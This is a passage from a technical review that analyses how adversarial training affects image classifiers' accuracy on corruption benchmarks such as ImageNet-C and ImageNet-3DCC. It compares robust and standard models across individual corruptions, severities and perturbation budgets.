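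| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 40.7 | ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Swin-B | 76.8% | 39.3 | ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 29.6 | 9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.1% | 36.5 | ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 23.3 | 13.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.1% | 36.5 | ViT-B | 75.8% | 34.3 | 2.2 |
| XCiT-S | 73.3% | 28.5 | ViT-S | 74.4% | 32.0 | −3.5 |

In four of these five pairs, the robust model does better on corrupted images. One reading is that robust models keep more of their accuracy under corruption than their clean accuracy predicts. For example, adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt-L's clean accuracy by 6.2 points and its corruption score by 14.7. The standard ResNet-152 has almost the same deficit in clean accuracy relative to the standard ConvNeXt-L, 6.1 points, but its corruption score is 24.7 points lower. On this reading, the lower clean accuracy more than accounts for the corruption gap, and adversarial training prevents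 part of the expected loss.

The XCiT-S result is weak evidence against this reading. Between those two standard models, each point of clean accuracy corresponds to about four points of corruption score. XCiT-S is 1.1 points less accurate than ViT-S on clean images, which could explain its whole deficit.

The lead in these pairs may instead come from comparing a modern network with an old one. ConvNeXt-L has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-152, and Swin-B has twice as many as ResNet-101. The training recipes, including the augmentation, may also differ. Any of these differences could raise a corruption score at a given clean accuracy, so these pairs don't show that adversarial training caused the lead.

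The standard models in ARES-Bench support this objection. Five of them have clean accuracies between 74% and 76%:

- ResNet-50: 23.3
- DenseNet-121: 26.6
- ViT-S: 32.0
- ViT-B: 34.3
- ViT-L: 35.4

Without adversarial training, the models' corruption scores differ by up to 12.1 points, more than the lead of ConvNeXt-L or Swin-B in the table. The robust ConvNeXt-S leads ResNet-50 by 13.2 points but ViT-B by only 2.2.

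### The ResNet comparison

Comparing two ResNets removes the difference in design. The robust ResNet-152 has a clean accuracy of 72.4% and a corruption score of 24.4, compared with 75.9% and 23.3 for the standard ResNet-50. The robust network is slightly better on corrupted images despite being 3.5 points worse on clean ones, which again suggests that it keeps more accuracy than expected.

The remaining explanations are size and augmentation. Under standard training, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raises the corruption score by 7.4 points, so the extra depth alone could more than offset a moderate loss. The robust network probably also had heavier augmentation.

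A ResNet-50 can also depart from the trend without being trained on adversarial examples. The benchmark includes one pre-trained with MoCo v3, a self-supervised method that trains a network to produce similar features for different views of the same image. This ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 74.6%, lower than the normally trained ResNet-50's, but its corruption score of 26.1 is higher than that of both the normally trained network and the robust ResNet-152.

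The evidence therefore suggests that adversarial training lowers average accuracy on corrupted images no more than the loss of clean accuracy would predict. It does not show the stronger claim that adversarial training makes a network keep more accuracy on these images than other kinds of training would. Nor does it show that lower clean accuracy causes the loss on corruptions. Some other change in the network could lower both, in which case raising clean accuracy would not necessarily raise accuracy on corrupted images.

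### Choosing a model and measuring the effect of training

Comparing models at equal clean accuracy is most useful to someone who already uses a particular model. A user who runs a standard ResNet-152 and needs resistance to attacks could switch to the robust ConvNeXt-L, which is almost as accurate on clean images and 10.0 points more accurate on corrupted ones, but has over three times as many parameters. It does not matter to this user whether the gain comes from the architecture, the augmentation or the adversarial examples, because the new model includes all three.

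Comparing models at equal clean accuracy matters less to a user who can choose any model. If that user can run a ConvNeXt-L and doesn't need resistance to adversarial attacks, the standard version is better than the adversarially trained one on both clean accuracy (84.3%) and mCE (55.4). Effective robustness and relative mCE are poor guides to this choice because a model can lose fewer points under corruption and still make more mistakes.

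Researchers who want to measure the total effect of adversarial training should not equalise clean accuracy, because the fall in clean accuracy is part of that effect. They need matched pairs of models like those of Tang and colleagues. The same-architecture comparisons in ARES-Bench only approximate such pairs.

Testing whether adversarial training harms corruption accuracy beyond its effect on clean accuracy requires comparing a robust network with one of the same design and size whose clean accuracy is lower for a reason unrelated to attacks, such as a shortage of training images. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of ImageNet. The smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on a new set of ordinary photographs unchanged. Their printed table gives no corruption scores for these networks. Testing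 them alongside a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C would give a much better estimate of the corruption accuracy to expect from a ResNet-50 at 62% clean accuracy than a line through AlexNet and SqueezeNet can.

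## Which corruptions and severities do robust models handle better or worse?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on some ImageNet-C corruptions and raises it on others. In the robust networks with published scores for each corruption, accuracy falls sharply on fog and low contrast and usually falls on noise and most kinds of blur. It rises on pixelation and, in most of these networks, on JPEG compression, frosted glass and elastic distortion. An average loss of ten points therefore describes few of the 15 corruptions well.

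### A robust transformer with scores for each corruption

Rusak and colleagues list the accuracy on every corruption for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 that score about ten points below the standard versions. *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer* (Berrios and Deza, 2022) reports similar scores for a CrossViT-18, a vision transformer with two streams that process image patches of different sizes and exchange information through attention.

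Berrios and Deza wanted a network whose internal responses resemble those of the primate visual system. They fine-tuned a normally trained CrossViT-18 for five epochs on single-step adversarial examples with an L∞ budget of 2/255. In one version, they also rotated the training images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. That version came second in the 2022 Brain-Score competition, which ranks models by their resemblance to primate vision. They had expected such a model to handle common corruptions well too, and its poor scores surprised them.

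| CrossViT-18 | Clean accuracy | mCE | Accuracy under a 20-step attack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.1% | 51.0 | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned with rotations | 79.2% | 73.1 | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with adversarial examples | 64.6% | 88.8 | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuned with both | 73.5% | 79.5 | 54.2% |

The version with the worst mCE, 88.8, is not a robust model, so its score is poor evidence about how robust models handle corruptions. Its accuracy is 59.9% under a one-step attack at 2/255 but only 2.1% under the 20-step attack, which means it resists little more than the kind of attack used in its training.

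The version trained with both rotations and adversarial examples is robust, and its mCE is 28.5 points higher than the original network's. Adversarial examples probably don't explain most of that increase, because fine-tuning with rotations alone raised the mCE by 22.1 points. The rotation-only version is therefore the best available comparison, and the robust version's mCE is 6.4 points higher. The comparison is still imperfect because Berrios and Deza mention turning a quarter of the images grey only for their best model, and because the two kinds of training may interact.

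### The profile across the 15 corruptions

The CrossViT figures below are all accuracies calculated from the corruption errors that Berrios and Deza report. Multiplying a corruption error by AlexNet's error, which comes from Rusak and colleagues' scores, gives the model's error. On fog, for example, the robust CrossViT has a corruption error of 107.9 and AlexNet is wrong 81.9% of the time, so the CrossViT's error is 107.9% of 81.9%, or 88.4%, and its accuracy is 11.6%.

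| Network | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 26.7% | 35.1% | 46.1% | 45.6% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 17.3% | 28.5% | 26.7% | 40.7% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 33.2% | 41.7% | 50.7% | 51.2% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-152, robust | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.5% | 42.2% | 35.0% |
| CrossViT-18, rotations only | 31.8% | 36.9% | 49.5% | 47.8% | 42.2% |
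| CrossViT-18, robust | 26.3% | 33.1% | 36.6% | 47.4% | 36.5% |

In all three pairs, the robust network trails its peer most on weather corruptions, by 12.9 to 19.4 points. The family averages hide large differences between individual corruptions. The CrossViT pair is almost level on digital corruptions only because the robust network's large gains on pixelation and JPEG compression offset its large loss on contrast. The next table gives the robust network's accuracy minus its peer's, in percentage points.

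| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | CrossViT-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −8.8 | −0.5 | −4.7 |
| Shot noise | −7.9 | +0.1 | −4.4 |
| Impulse noise | −11.4 | −4.8 | −7.6 |
| Defocus blur | −17.3 | −23.0 | −11.9 |
| Frosted glass | +4.0 | −1.1 | +5.5 |
| Motion blur | −8.3 | −17.5 | −7.9 |
| Zoom blur | −4.8 | −8.5 | −0.6 |
| Snow | −8.1 | +3.3 | −7.6 |
| Frost | −12.5 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
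| Fog | −40.0 | −44.5 | −35.7 |
| Brightness | −16.9 | −12.4 | −5.8 |
| Contrast | −31.3 | −33.5 | −28.0 |
| Elastic distortion | +0.2 | −3.9 | +2.7 |
| Pixelation | +8.6 | +3.6 | +12.9 |
| JPEG compression | +2.9 | −2.5 | +10.7 |

Fog and contrast cause by far the largest accuracy losses. Adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 45.8% to 5.8% on fog and from 39.1% to 7.8% on contrast, and all three robust networks do worse than AlexNet on both. These two corruptions account for about half of the total loss for the ResNets and three quarters of it for the CrossViT. Without them, the average loss would shrink from 10.1 to 6.2 points for ResNet-50, from 10.0 to 5.4 for ResNet-152 and from 5.7 to 1.6 for the CrossViT. The average therefore depends heavily on which corruptions the suite includes, and a user whose images never contain haze or low contrast would lose much less accuracy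 than the ImageNet-C score suggests.

The robust ResNet-50 and CrossViT gain on the same four corruptions: frosted glass, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. The AlexNet that Shafahi and colleagues trained against universal perturbations also gains on these four, rising from 28.2% to 42.3% on pixelation and from 39.4% to 47.1% on JPEG. The three networks are so different that this shared pattern is unlikely to be chance. ResNet-152 fits the pattern less well. It gains only on pixelation and snow, but its losses on frosted glass, elastic distortion and JPEG are much smaller than its average loss.

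Brightness is a useful reference point because it barely hides the object. The CrossViT loses 5.8 points on it and 5.7 on clean images, while ResNet-50 loses 16.9 points on it and about 15 on clean images. Losses of this size may therefore come from lower clean accuracy rather than a weakness to the corruption. By that standard, the robust ResNet-50 has a clear specific weakness only to fog and contrast, and perhaps a slight one to defocus blur. On eleven of the 15 corruptions, it loses less than it does on clean images.

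On noise, the robust ResNet-152 stays much closer to its peer than the robust ResNet-50 does. ImageNet-C noise is much stronger than the changes made to images in adversarial training. Rusak and colleagues report Gaussian noise standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the mildest is about five times a budget of 4/255. ResNet-152's better result could come from its larger budget, which Liu and colleagues give as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, or from its denoising layers.

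Token-based discrete adversarial training produces a similar but milder profile. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao et al., 2022) reports that it raises a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 41.1%. Accuracy on frosted glass rises from 26.8% to 33.7%, while fog and contrast lose only a few points. A ViT trained the same way improves on all 15 corruptions, so training on adversarial examples does not have to cause the collapse seen in Lp-robust networks.

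### Do robust models overtake at high severity?

Liu and colleagues also plot accuracy against severity for the models in ARES-Bench. The curves of standard, pre-trained and self-supervised models look much alike, but those of adversarially trained models flatten at high severity. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a model somewhat resistant to severe corruption. They explain this by arguing that severe corruption destroys texture, the fine surface pattern of an object, but that shape survives, and adversarial training makes a network depend more on shape.

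A flat curve is weak evidence of resistance, as is a low relative mCE, because a model that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose. Suppose a standard model falls from 80% on clean images to 30% at the highest severity, and a robust one falls from 65% to 25%. The robust model's curve is flatter because it loses 40 points instead of 50, but it is less accurate at both ends and may be less accurate at every severity in between. A curve can also flatten because the model has almost no accuracy left to lose. The robust ResNet-50 averages 5.8% over the five severities of fog, so its accuracy at the highest severity is at most 5.8%, assuming accuracy never rises as the fog thickens.

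A robust model that overtakes its standard peer would be evidence of real resistance, and this happens on some individual corruptions. The robust ResNet-50 is about 15 points behind its standard peer on clean images but 8.6 points ahead on average over the five severities of pixelation, so it must be ahead on at least one severity. The same reasoning applies to the other three corruptions on which it gains, and to all four on which the robust CrossViT gains.

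Adversarially trained models are much less likely to overtake standard models on the average of all 15 corruptions. Liu and colleagues graph their curves without listing the accuracy at each severity, but the average scores limit the curves' possible shapes. For Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, for example, the gap is about 15 points on clean images and averages 10.1 points over the severities. If the gap shrank by the same amount at each step, it would still be about seven points at the highest severity.

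The robust ConvNeXt-B seems even less likely to overtake. It trails by 6.7 points on clean images and by 14.4 on the 1 − mCE scale, or roughly 11 points of accuracy, so its gap grows once the images are corrupted. To draw level at the highest severity, it would have to trail by about 14 points on average over the other four severities and then close the whole gap at the last. That isn't impossible, but it would require more than a slight flattening. XCiT-L has the same problem, with a gap that grows from 7.9 points on clean images to roughly 14 on corrupted ones.

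ViT-B is the clearest exception. The robust version scores 2.4 points lower than the standard one on clean images but 2.3 points higher on ImageNet-C, so it almost certainly overtakes it at some severity. However, the standard ViT-B is a weak baseline.

### How far does shape explain the results?

If robust networks depend on shape, they should do well on images that have lost their texture. Liu and colleagues test this with Stylized-ImageNet, the set of repainted photographs in their benchmark. Adversarial training raises accuracy on it from 7.4% to 13.2% for ResNet-50 and from 10.9% to 22.2% for ViT-B, but barely changes it for ConvNeXt-S (21.8% to 22.0%) and lowers it for XCiT-S (19.5% to 18.4%).

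The shape explanation fits the gains on pixelation, frosted glass and JPEG compression, which spoil fine detail but leave outlines roughly in place. It doesn't fit the results on defocus blur, which also removes texture, but on which the three robust networks lose 12 to 23 points. It also doesn't explain the losses on noise in two of the three pairs.

A stronger preference for shape can also accompany higher overall accuracy on corrupted images. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, trained ResNet-50s without adversarial examples and found that the first layers are most stable under corruption early in training. Freezing those layers partway through training raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting them to an earlier state and then training them more slowly raised it to 43.1%. The paper associates these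 gains with a stronger preference for shape, among other changes. Adversarial training also increases the use of shape but lowers average accuracy, so a preference for shape is not enough to predict whether a network will do well on ImageNet-C.

### The frequency account

A related explanation describes images in terms of frequency. Fourier analysis splits an image into wave patterns. Low frequencies carry slow changes, such as the difference between a bright sky and dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur or the weave of a cloth. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, linked the frequencies that a corruption affects to the robustness of differently trained classifiers. Applied to adversarial training, the argument has four steps:

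1. Each corruption has its own spectrum, meaning the mix of frequencies that it changes. Pixelation and JPEG compression mainly alter high frequencies, while fog adds a smooth haze at low ones.
2. Adversarial changes are mostly high-frequency signals.
3. A network trained on them learns to rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones.
4. It should then cope better with corruptions that damage high frequencies, and worse with those that damage the low frequencies it now depends on.

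Liu and colleagues tested the third step. They passed each image through a low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above a cut-off, and then raised the cut-off until the network classified the image correctly. The lowest cut-off that works, $f_c(x_i)$, shows how much detail the network needs for image $x_i$. Averaging over the $N'$ images that the network classifies correctly without a filter gives its frequency bias:

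$$f_{bias}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\min f_c(x_i)$$

A lower value means that the network can manage with coarser images.

| Architecture | Frequency bias, standard | Frequency bias, robust | 1 − mCE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 30.0 | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.1 | 22.5 | 38.8 |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 | 36.6 |
| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 | 32.0 |
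| Swin-B | 28.1 | 21.6 | 39.3 |

Adversarial training lowers the frequency bias of every architecture that Liu and colleagues tested, so the third step has good support. However, the measure has a weakness because it leaves out images the network gets wrong. A robust network gets more images wrong, and if those are the ones that need the most detail, its average would fall even if it processed the rest in the same way. This effect is probably not the main cause of the drop. The standard Swin-L is more accurate than the standard Swin-B, so its average includes more of the hard images, yet its frequency bias is lower (24.9 against 28.1).

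The account also predicts fairly well which corruptions robust networks handle better or worse than standard ones. They gain on pixelation and JPEG compression and lose most on fog. The main exception is defocus blur, under which the robust ResNet-50 keeps only 35% of its clean accuracy while the standard one keeps 51%. The account predicts the opposite, because defocus blur removes high frequencies, much as the low-pass filter does, and a network that needs less detail should handle that better.

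Faint edges might explain these differences. Blur, fog and low contrast all make neighbouring parts of an image closer in brightness. An edge of 30 brightness levels, reduced to a tenth, is only three levels high, so an attacker with a budget of 4/255 could add or erase it. A network trained to give the same answer despite such changes may have learned to ignore edges this faint. Pixelation and frosted glass move edges but leave many of them strong. None of these papers tests this explanation.

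The frequency measure is much less useful for predicting a model's overall score. The robust ResNet-50 and ViT-B have similar frequency biases (22.8 and 21.3) but score 15.3 and 36.6 on the 1 − mCE scale. XCiT-L needs more detail than the robust ResNet-50 and scores twice as high. Some property of the architecture or training recipe must explain these differences. An average over 15 corruptions is also a poor test of the frequency explanation, which predicts gains on some corruptions and losses on others.

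Relying on low frequencies does not necessarily lower a model's average performance across corruptions. Berrios and Deza cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues, which found that models that resist both adversarial attacks and common corruptions are generally biased toward low-frequency information. That bias may help explain which corruptions a robust model fails on, but it cannot be the whole reason for the corruption gap.

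### Larger and newer robust models

The detailed results come from two ResNets released in 2019 and a CrossViT from 2022, none of which is among the strongest robust models. For their robust ConvNeXts and Swins, Liu and colleagues publish only the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C. They must have measured the error on each corruption to calculate that average, and releasing those figures would show whether large robust models still fail on fog.

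The average gives a rough idea of what to expect from the robust ConvNeXt-B. It trails its standard peer by about 11 accuracy points, or some 170 points summed over the 15 corruptions. In the ResNets, fog and contrast together account for a loss of 71 to 78 points. If the robust ConvNeXt-B lost the same amount on these two, it would still trail by an average of about seven points on the other 13. Fog and contrast could account for a larger share of its gap, because the standard ConvNeXt-B probably does better in fog than an old ResNet and so has more accuracy to lose.

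Recent work on individual corruptions mostly concerns other kinds of training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tunes a ViT-B/16 on photographs with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, and calls this "adversarial" although it involves no attack. Each version trained on 10,000 altered images. Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred images, with the largest gain from the strongest training blur, and hardly changed accuracy on clean images. The test used only 1,000 images, so small differences may be due to chance. Zimmerli and colleagues (2025) use a version of ImageNet-C with 19 corruptions instead of 15. Because a robust model's average depends so much on two corruptions, adding four others could noticeably change the gap between it and a comparable standard model.

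## Do 3D corruptions and other test suites give the same answer?

Fog and low contrast account for about half of the robust ResNets' loss on ImageNet-C, so a suite with a different mix of corruptions could show a larger gap, a smaller one or none. Researchers have built several such suites but have rarely published scores for large adversarially trained models on them, so it is still unclear how much the gap for these models depends on the suite.

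### Why one suite is not enough

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a shared suite partly to stop researchers from changing the evaluation criteria or picking the corruptions that suit their own method. But training methods can gradually come to fit a fixed suite. Researchers are not supposed to train on the 15 test corruptions, but some augmentation methods produce similar images. For example, RandAugment changes contrast, which is also one of the 15 corruptions.

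*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun et al., 2021) found that the similarity between augmented and corrupted images strongly predicts a model's error on a corruption. It measured similarity in a feature space designed to reflect how people perceive it. Augmentation can help even if only a small fraction of the training images resemble the test images.

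Augmentation that resembles the test corruptions affects the corruption gap whenever the standard and robust models were trained with different augmentation. The robust XCiTs had only basic augmentation, while vision transformers are usually trained with heavy augmentation. Part of their large gap on ImageNet-C may come from this resemblance, and that part should shrink on a suite of corruptions less like the augmentation.

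### How 3D Common Corruptions work

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) object in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* that ImageNet-C ignores scene geometry. For example, its motion blur is equally strong across the whole image, whereas a real moving camera blurs a nearby fence more than distant hills. Real fog also obscures the hills more than the fence. Their test suite uses each pixel's distance from the camera to reproduce these effects.

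- For focus blur, the software cuts the image into layers by depth and keeps one region sharp. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that region and then recombines the layers. One version focuses on the near part of the scene and another on the far part.
- For camera motion, the software turns the image into a cloud of points in space and renders it from several positions along a path. An inpainting method fills in areas that the original camera could not see. Combining the views produces the blur. The camera moves across the scene in one version and along the line of sight in the other.
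- For fog, the software thickens the haze with distance.

The fog follows a standard optical model:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R$ is the clean image, $A$ is the light scattered by the air, $d$ is depth and $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of light from the scene that reaches the camera. If two neighbouring pixels are at the same depth, fog multiplies their difference in brightness by $t$. With $\beta=0.5$, an edge of 30 brightness levels shrinks to about 18 levels at depth 1 and to 4 levels at depth 4. Fog in this model therefore reduces contrast more at greater distances, so its effect on a classifier depends partly on how far away the object is.

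Of the 20 corruptions in the full suite, 17 need depth information. The other three are low-light noise, ISO noise (the grain that appears at high camera sensitivity) and colour quantisation, which reduces the number of colours. Even video compression needs depth, because the software first makes a short video from the photograph by moving a virtual camera, then compresses the video and keeps one frame.

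ImageNet has no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimate depth with MiDaS, a network that predicts it from a single photograph. They released their benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, in May 2022. It contains 12 of their 20 corruptions, each at five severities, and leaves out changes of viewpoint, partly hidden objects and some lighting effects.

| Kind of damage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|
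| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | ISO, low-light |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Near focus, far focus, two kinds of camera motion |
| Weather and lighting | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Fog, flash |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Two kinds of video compression, transmission errors, colour quantisation |

The evidence that these images are realistic is indirect. Kar and colleagues made two versions of 200 images, one with their focus blur and one with Adobe After Effects, and found a correlation of 0.80 between a model's errors on the two versions. In a separate test, errors on images made with true depth and with predicted depth had a correlation of 0.79. The models in these tests predicted scene geometry instead of naming objects, and the images did not come from ImageNet. After Effects images are also synthetic, so the first test doesn't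 measure how closely the blur matches that of a real camera.

The 3D corruptions add variety to the 2D ones but partly overlap with them. Kar and colleagues compared the errors that a model predicting surface orientation made under different corruptions. The average correlation was 0.32 between pairs of 2D corruptions, 0.28 between pairs of 3D corruptions and 0.30 between mixed pairs. On this measure, a 3D corruption is about as similar to a 2D one as two 2D corruptions are to each other.

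### Robust models on ImageNet-3DCC

Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to RobustBench in May 2022 because, they say, its corruptions are more realistic and existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C.

Only one of the 12 models in RobustBench's ImageNet corruption table is Lp-robust. This model, the Wide-ResNet-50-2, scores 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-C than a smaller standard ResNet-50. A comparison on ImageNet-3DCC would therefore include only one robust model and no standard model of the same size. The table in the project's documentation lists only ImageNet-C accuracy, so it does not show whether the gap or the ranking is the same on ImageNet-3DCC.

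A much better comparison would test the robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L from ARES-Bench beside their standard versions, to show whether the losses on ImageNet-C extend to the 3D suite. This would take little work. The same software library offers both robust models for download, and its documentation includes a script that tests a model on 5,000 images for each corruption and severity, or 300,000 corrupted images in all.

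Kar and colleagues tested several ImageNet models on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, but the models were trained with augmentation and were not Lp-robust. The general trends were similar, with some notable exceptions. Rusak and colleagues' noise training beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but only equals it on ImageNet-3DCC, and adding DeepAugment to AugMix helps far more on ImageNet-C. *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition*, which presents ImageNet-3DCC, concludes that the benchmark reveals weaknesses that ImageNet-C misses.

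These exceptions fit Mintun and colleagues' finding that a method can gain on ImageNet-C partly because its training images resemble the test images. They also matter for the choice of standard peer. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is one of the strongest peers on ImageNet-C, but its advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50 would probably be smaller on ImageNet-3DCC. Its lead over a robust ResNet-50 could shrink too, unless the robust network also does worse.

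Some models do almost equally well on both suites. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (Tian et al., 2022) reports 65.31% accuracy on ImageNet-3DCC for a DeiT-B, a vision transformer. This DeiT-B also leads RobustBench's ImageNet-C table, with 67.55%. Its training included adversarial noise, but it is not an Lp-robust model, so its scores are not evidence about the corruption gap.

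Kar and colleagues tested adversarial training on a different task. They trained UNets, which output a value for every pixel, to estimate depth and surface orientation. Adversarial training lowered the average error under 3D corruptions, as did the other methods they tried, but all the errors remained well above the ordinary network's error on clean images. This result is more favourable than the one for ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-C, but the task, architecture and training images all differ, so the 3D corruptions may not be the reason.

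The mix of corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC doesn't settle the question either, since it could help or hurt robust models. It has no separate contrast corruption, which might help them, though it does have fog. Its two kinds of video compression might also help, since two of the three robust networks with detailed scores gained on JPEG compression. But four of its 12 corruptions are focus or motion blur, and all three networks lost between 8 and 23 points on the defocus and motion blur in ImageNet-C.

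### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test whether augmentation helps on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They sampled new corruptions and chose ten that lie far from the original set in their feature space. Testing a robust model on this suite would help show whether its drop in accuracy is specific to the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s on both suites. Some were adversarially trained with PGD at several L2 and L∞ budgets. All 48 have exactly the same architecture, and none used extra training data. Gavrikov and Keuper prepared the test images the same way for every model, which avoids the kind of cropping error that once affected RobustBench.

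At an L2 budget of 0.25, adversarial training made almost no difference on either suite.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, 19 corruptions | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| L2 budget 0 | 40.90% | 39.70% |
| L2 budget 0.25 | 40.82% | 39.23% |

A perturbation budget of zero leaves the images unchanged, so the first network is in effect a standard model. The gap is 0.1 points on ImageNet-C and 0.5 on ImageNet-C-bar, both small enough to come from ordinary variation between training runs.

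The suites agree here, but the budget is very small. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm about 24 times that budget. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks trained to resist L∞ attacks of 4/255, and it provides no evidence about larger architectures.

Gavrikov and Keuper found that the 48 networks ranked in a similar order on many ImageNet test sets. Accuracy under PGD attack was an exception and did not correlate with results on most of the other tests. Resistance to attacks is therefore a poor guide to how a ResNet-50 will rank on other kinds of image change.

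Gavrikov and Keuper found that the relationship between a network's biases, such as a preference for shape, and its accuracy can weaken or even reverse among adversarially trained networks. Similarly, two corruption suites that rank a varied group of networks in the same order could rank the adversarially trained ones differently.

There is firmer support for the weakness to low contrast. Gavrikov and Keuper used a test that adds noise to grey, low-contrast images, and they had to adjust its scoring because adversarially trained models already do poorly on such images before any noise is added. The weakness is therefore not specific to how ImageNet-C lowers contrast.

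It is unclear whether ImageNet-C-bar gives the same answer for the largest robust models. ARES-Bench does not include it among its ten natural test sets, and RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboards also omit it, so neither benchmark has an ImageNet-C-bar score for a robust ConvNeXt, Swin or XCiT.

### The four extra ImageNet-C corruptions

Gavrikov and Keuper average the four tuning corruptions, which include speckle noise and spatter, with the main 15. Zimmerli and colleagues do the same, so these averages don't show how large the gap is on the four alone.

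It is still possible to work out how much the four could change the overall result. Rusak and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 is 10.1 points behind its standard peer on the main 15 corruptions. If $g$ is the average gap on the extra four, the gap on all 19 is:

$$\frac{15\times10.1+4g}{19}\approx 8.0+0.21g$$

If the two networks scored equally on the four extra corruptions, the overall gap would fall from 10.1 to 8.0 points. To close it, the robust network would need to lead by about 38 points on those four, but none of the three robust networks with detailed scores leads by more than 13 points on any of the main 15. The extra corruptions could therefore change the size of this gap noticeably, but they are very unlikely to reverse it.

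### ImageNet-P

ImageNet-P measures how stable predictions are, not how accurate they are, so a good score would not show that the corruption gap had closed. The only adversarially trained network that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested this way was the Tiny ImageNet model with adversarial logit pairing. ARES-Bench and RobustBench have no ImageNet-P scores for large robust models.

ImageNet-P measures whether a model's output stays stable under small changes, which adversarial training also teaches. But a change that looks small to a person can exceed the perturbation budget used in training, so robust models may not do well on ImageNet-P. If an image shifts by one pixel, values along a sharp edge can change by 100 levels, 25 times the limit of four.

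The video tests of Taori and colleagues are closer to what a user needs, because they also measure whether the predicted labels are correct. Robust ResNet-50s are less accurate on these tests, which suggests that their disadvantage extends beyond synthetic corruptions. This result does not show whether the same is true of ConvNeXts and transformers.

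## Does a weaker or differently used adversary raise corruption accuracy?

Developers of robust ImageNet models usually choose a perturbation budget to resist attacks, most often 4/255. A much smaller budget can raise corruption accuracy, but the gain is large only on small images. Methods that train on clean and adversarial images together raise corruption accuracy more on full ImageNet, though the two best-documented ones lack scores for accuracy under attack.

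### Tuning the budget on CIFAR-10

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) object in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that earlier studies tested public robust models without adjusting the perturbation budget. They trained ResNet-18s at a range of budgets and kept the model with the highest corruption accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the standard network has a corruption accuracy of about 74.5%. Adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 1/255 raises it to 82.7% and lowers clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, corruption accuracy is 73.8%, slightly below the standard network's. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of clean accuracy, which grows with the budget and eventually outweighs the benefit of adversarial training.

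An L2 budget does slightly better, with 83.4% at its best value of 0.1. This budget is far smaller than the changes that corruptions make. Fog on CIFAR-10 changes an image by an L2 distance of 2.8 at the mildest severity and 10.2 at the strongest. The benefit therefore extends to changes much larger than those used in training.

The best budget differs between corruptions. It is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise. On fog and contrast, adversarial training lowers accuracy even at the smallest budget tested, so a large budget is not the only cause of the drop, at least on CIFAR-10.

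Random noise of a fixed strength can replace the adversary, but the network then trains on changes of nearly the same size. In an image with $d$ values, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ almost always moves the image by a distance close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is about 2.8 for $\sigma=0.05$ on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on such images learns to handle changes of that size and can do worse on smaller ones. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it searches for the worst change anywhere within the budget. Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixes the problem for noise training and raises corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is higher than adversarial training achieves, but Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions.

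### A much smaller gain on ImageNet-100

Kireev and colleagues repeated the search on ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth ImageNet class. The table gives their 2021 scores for each method at its best budget or noise level.

| ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.3% | 48.4% |
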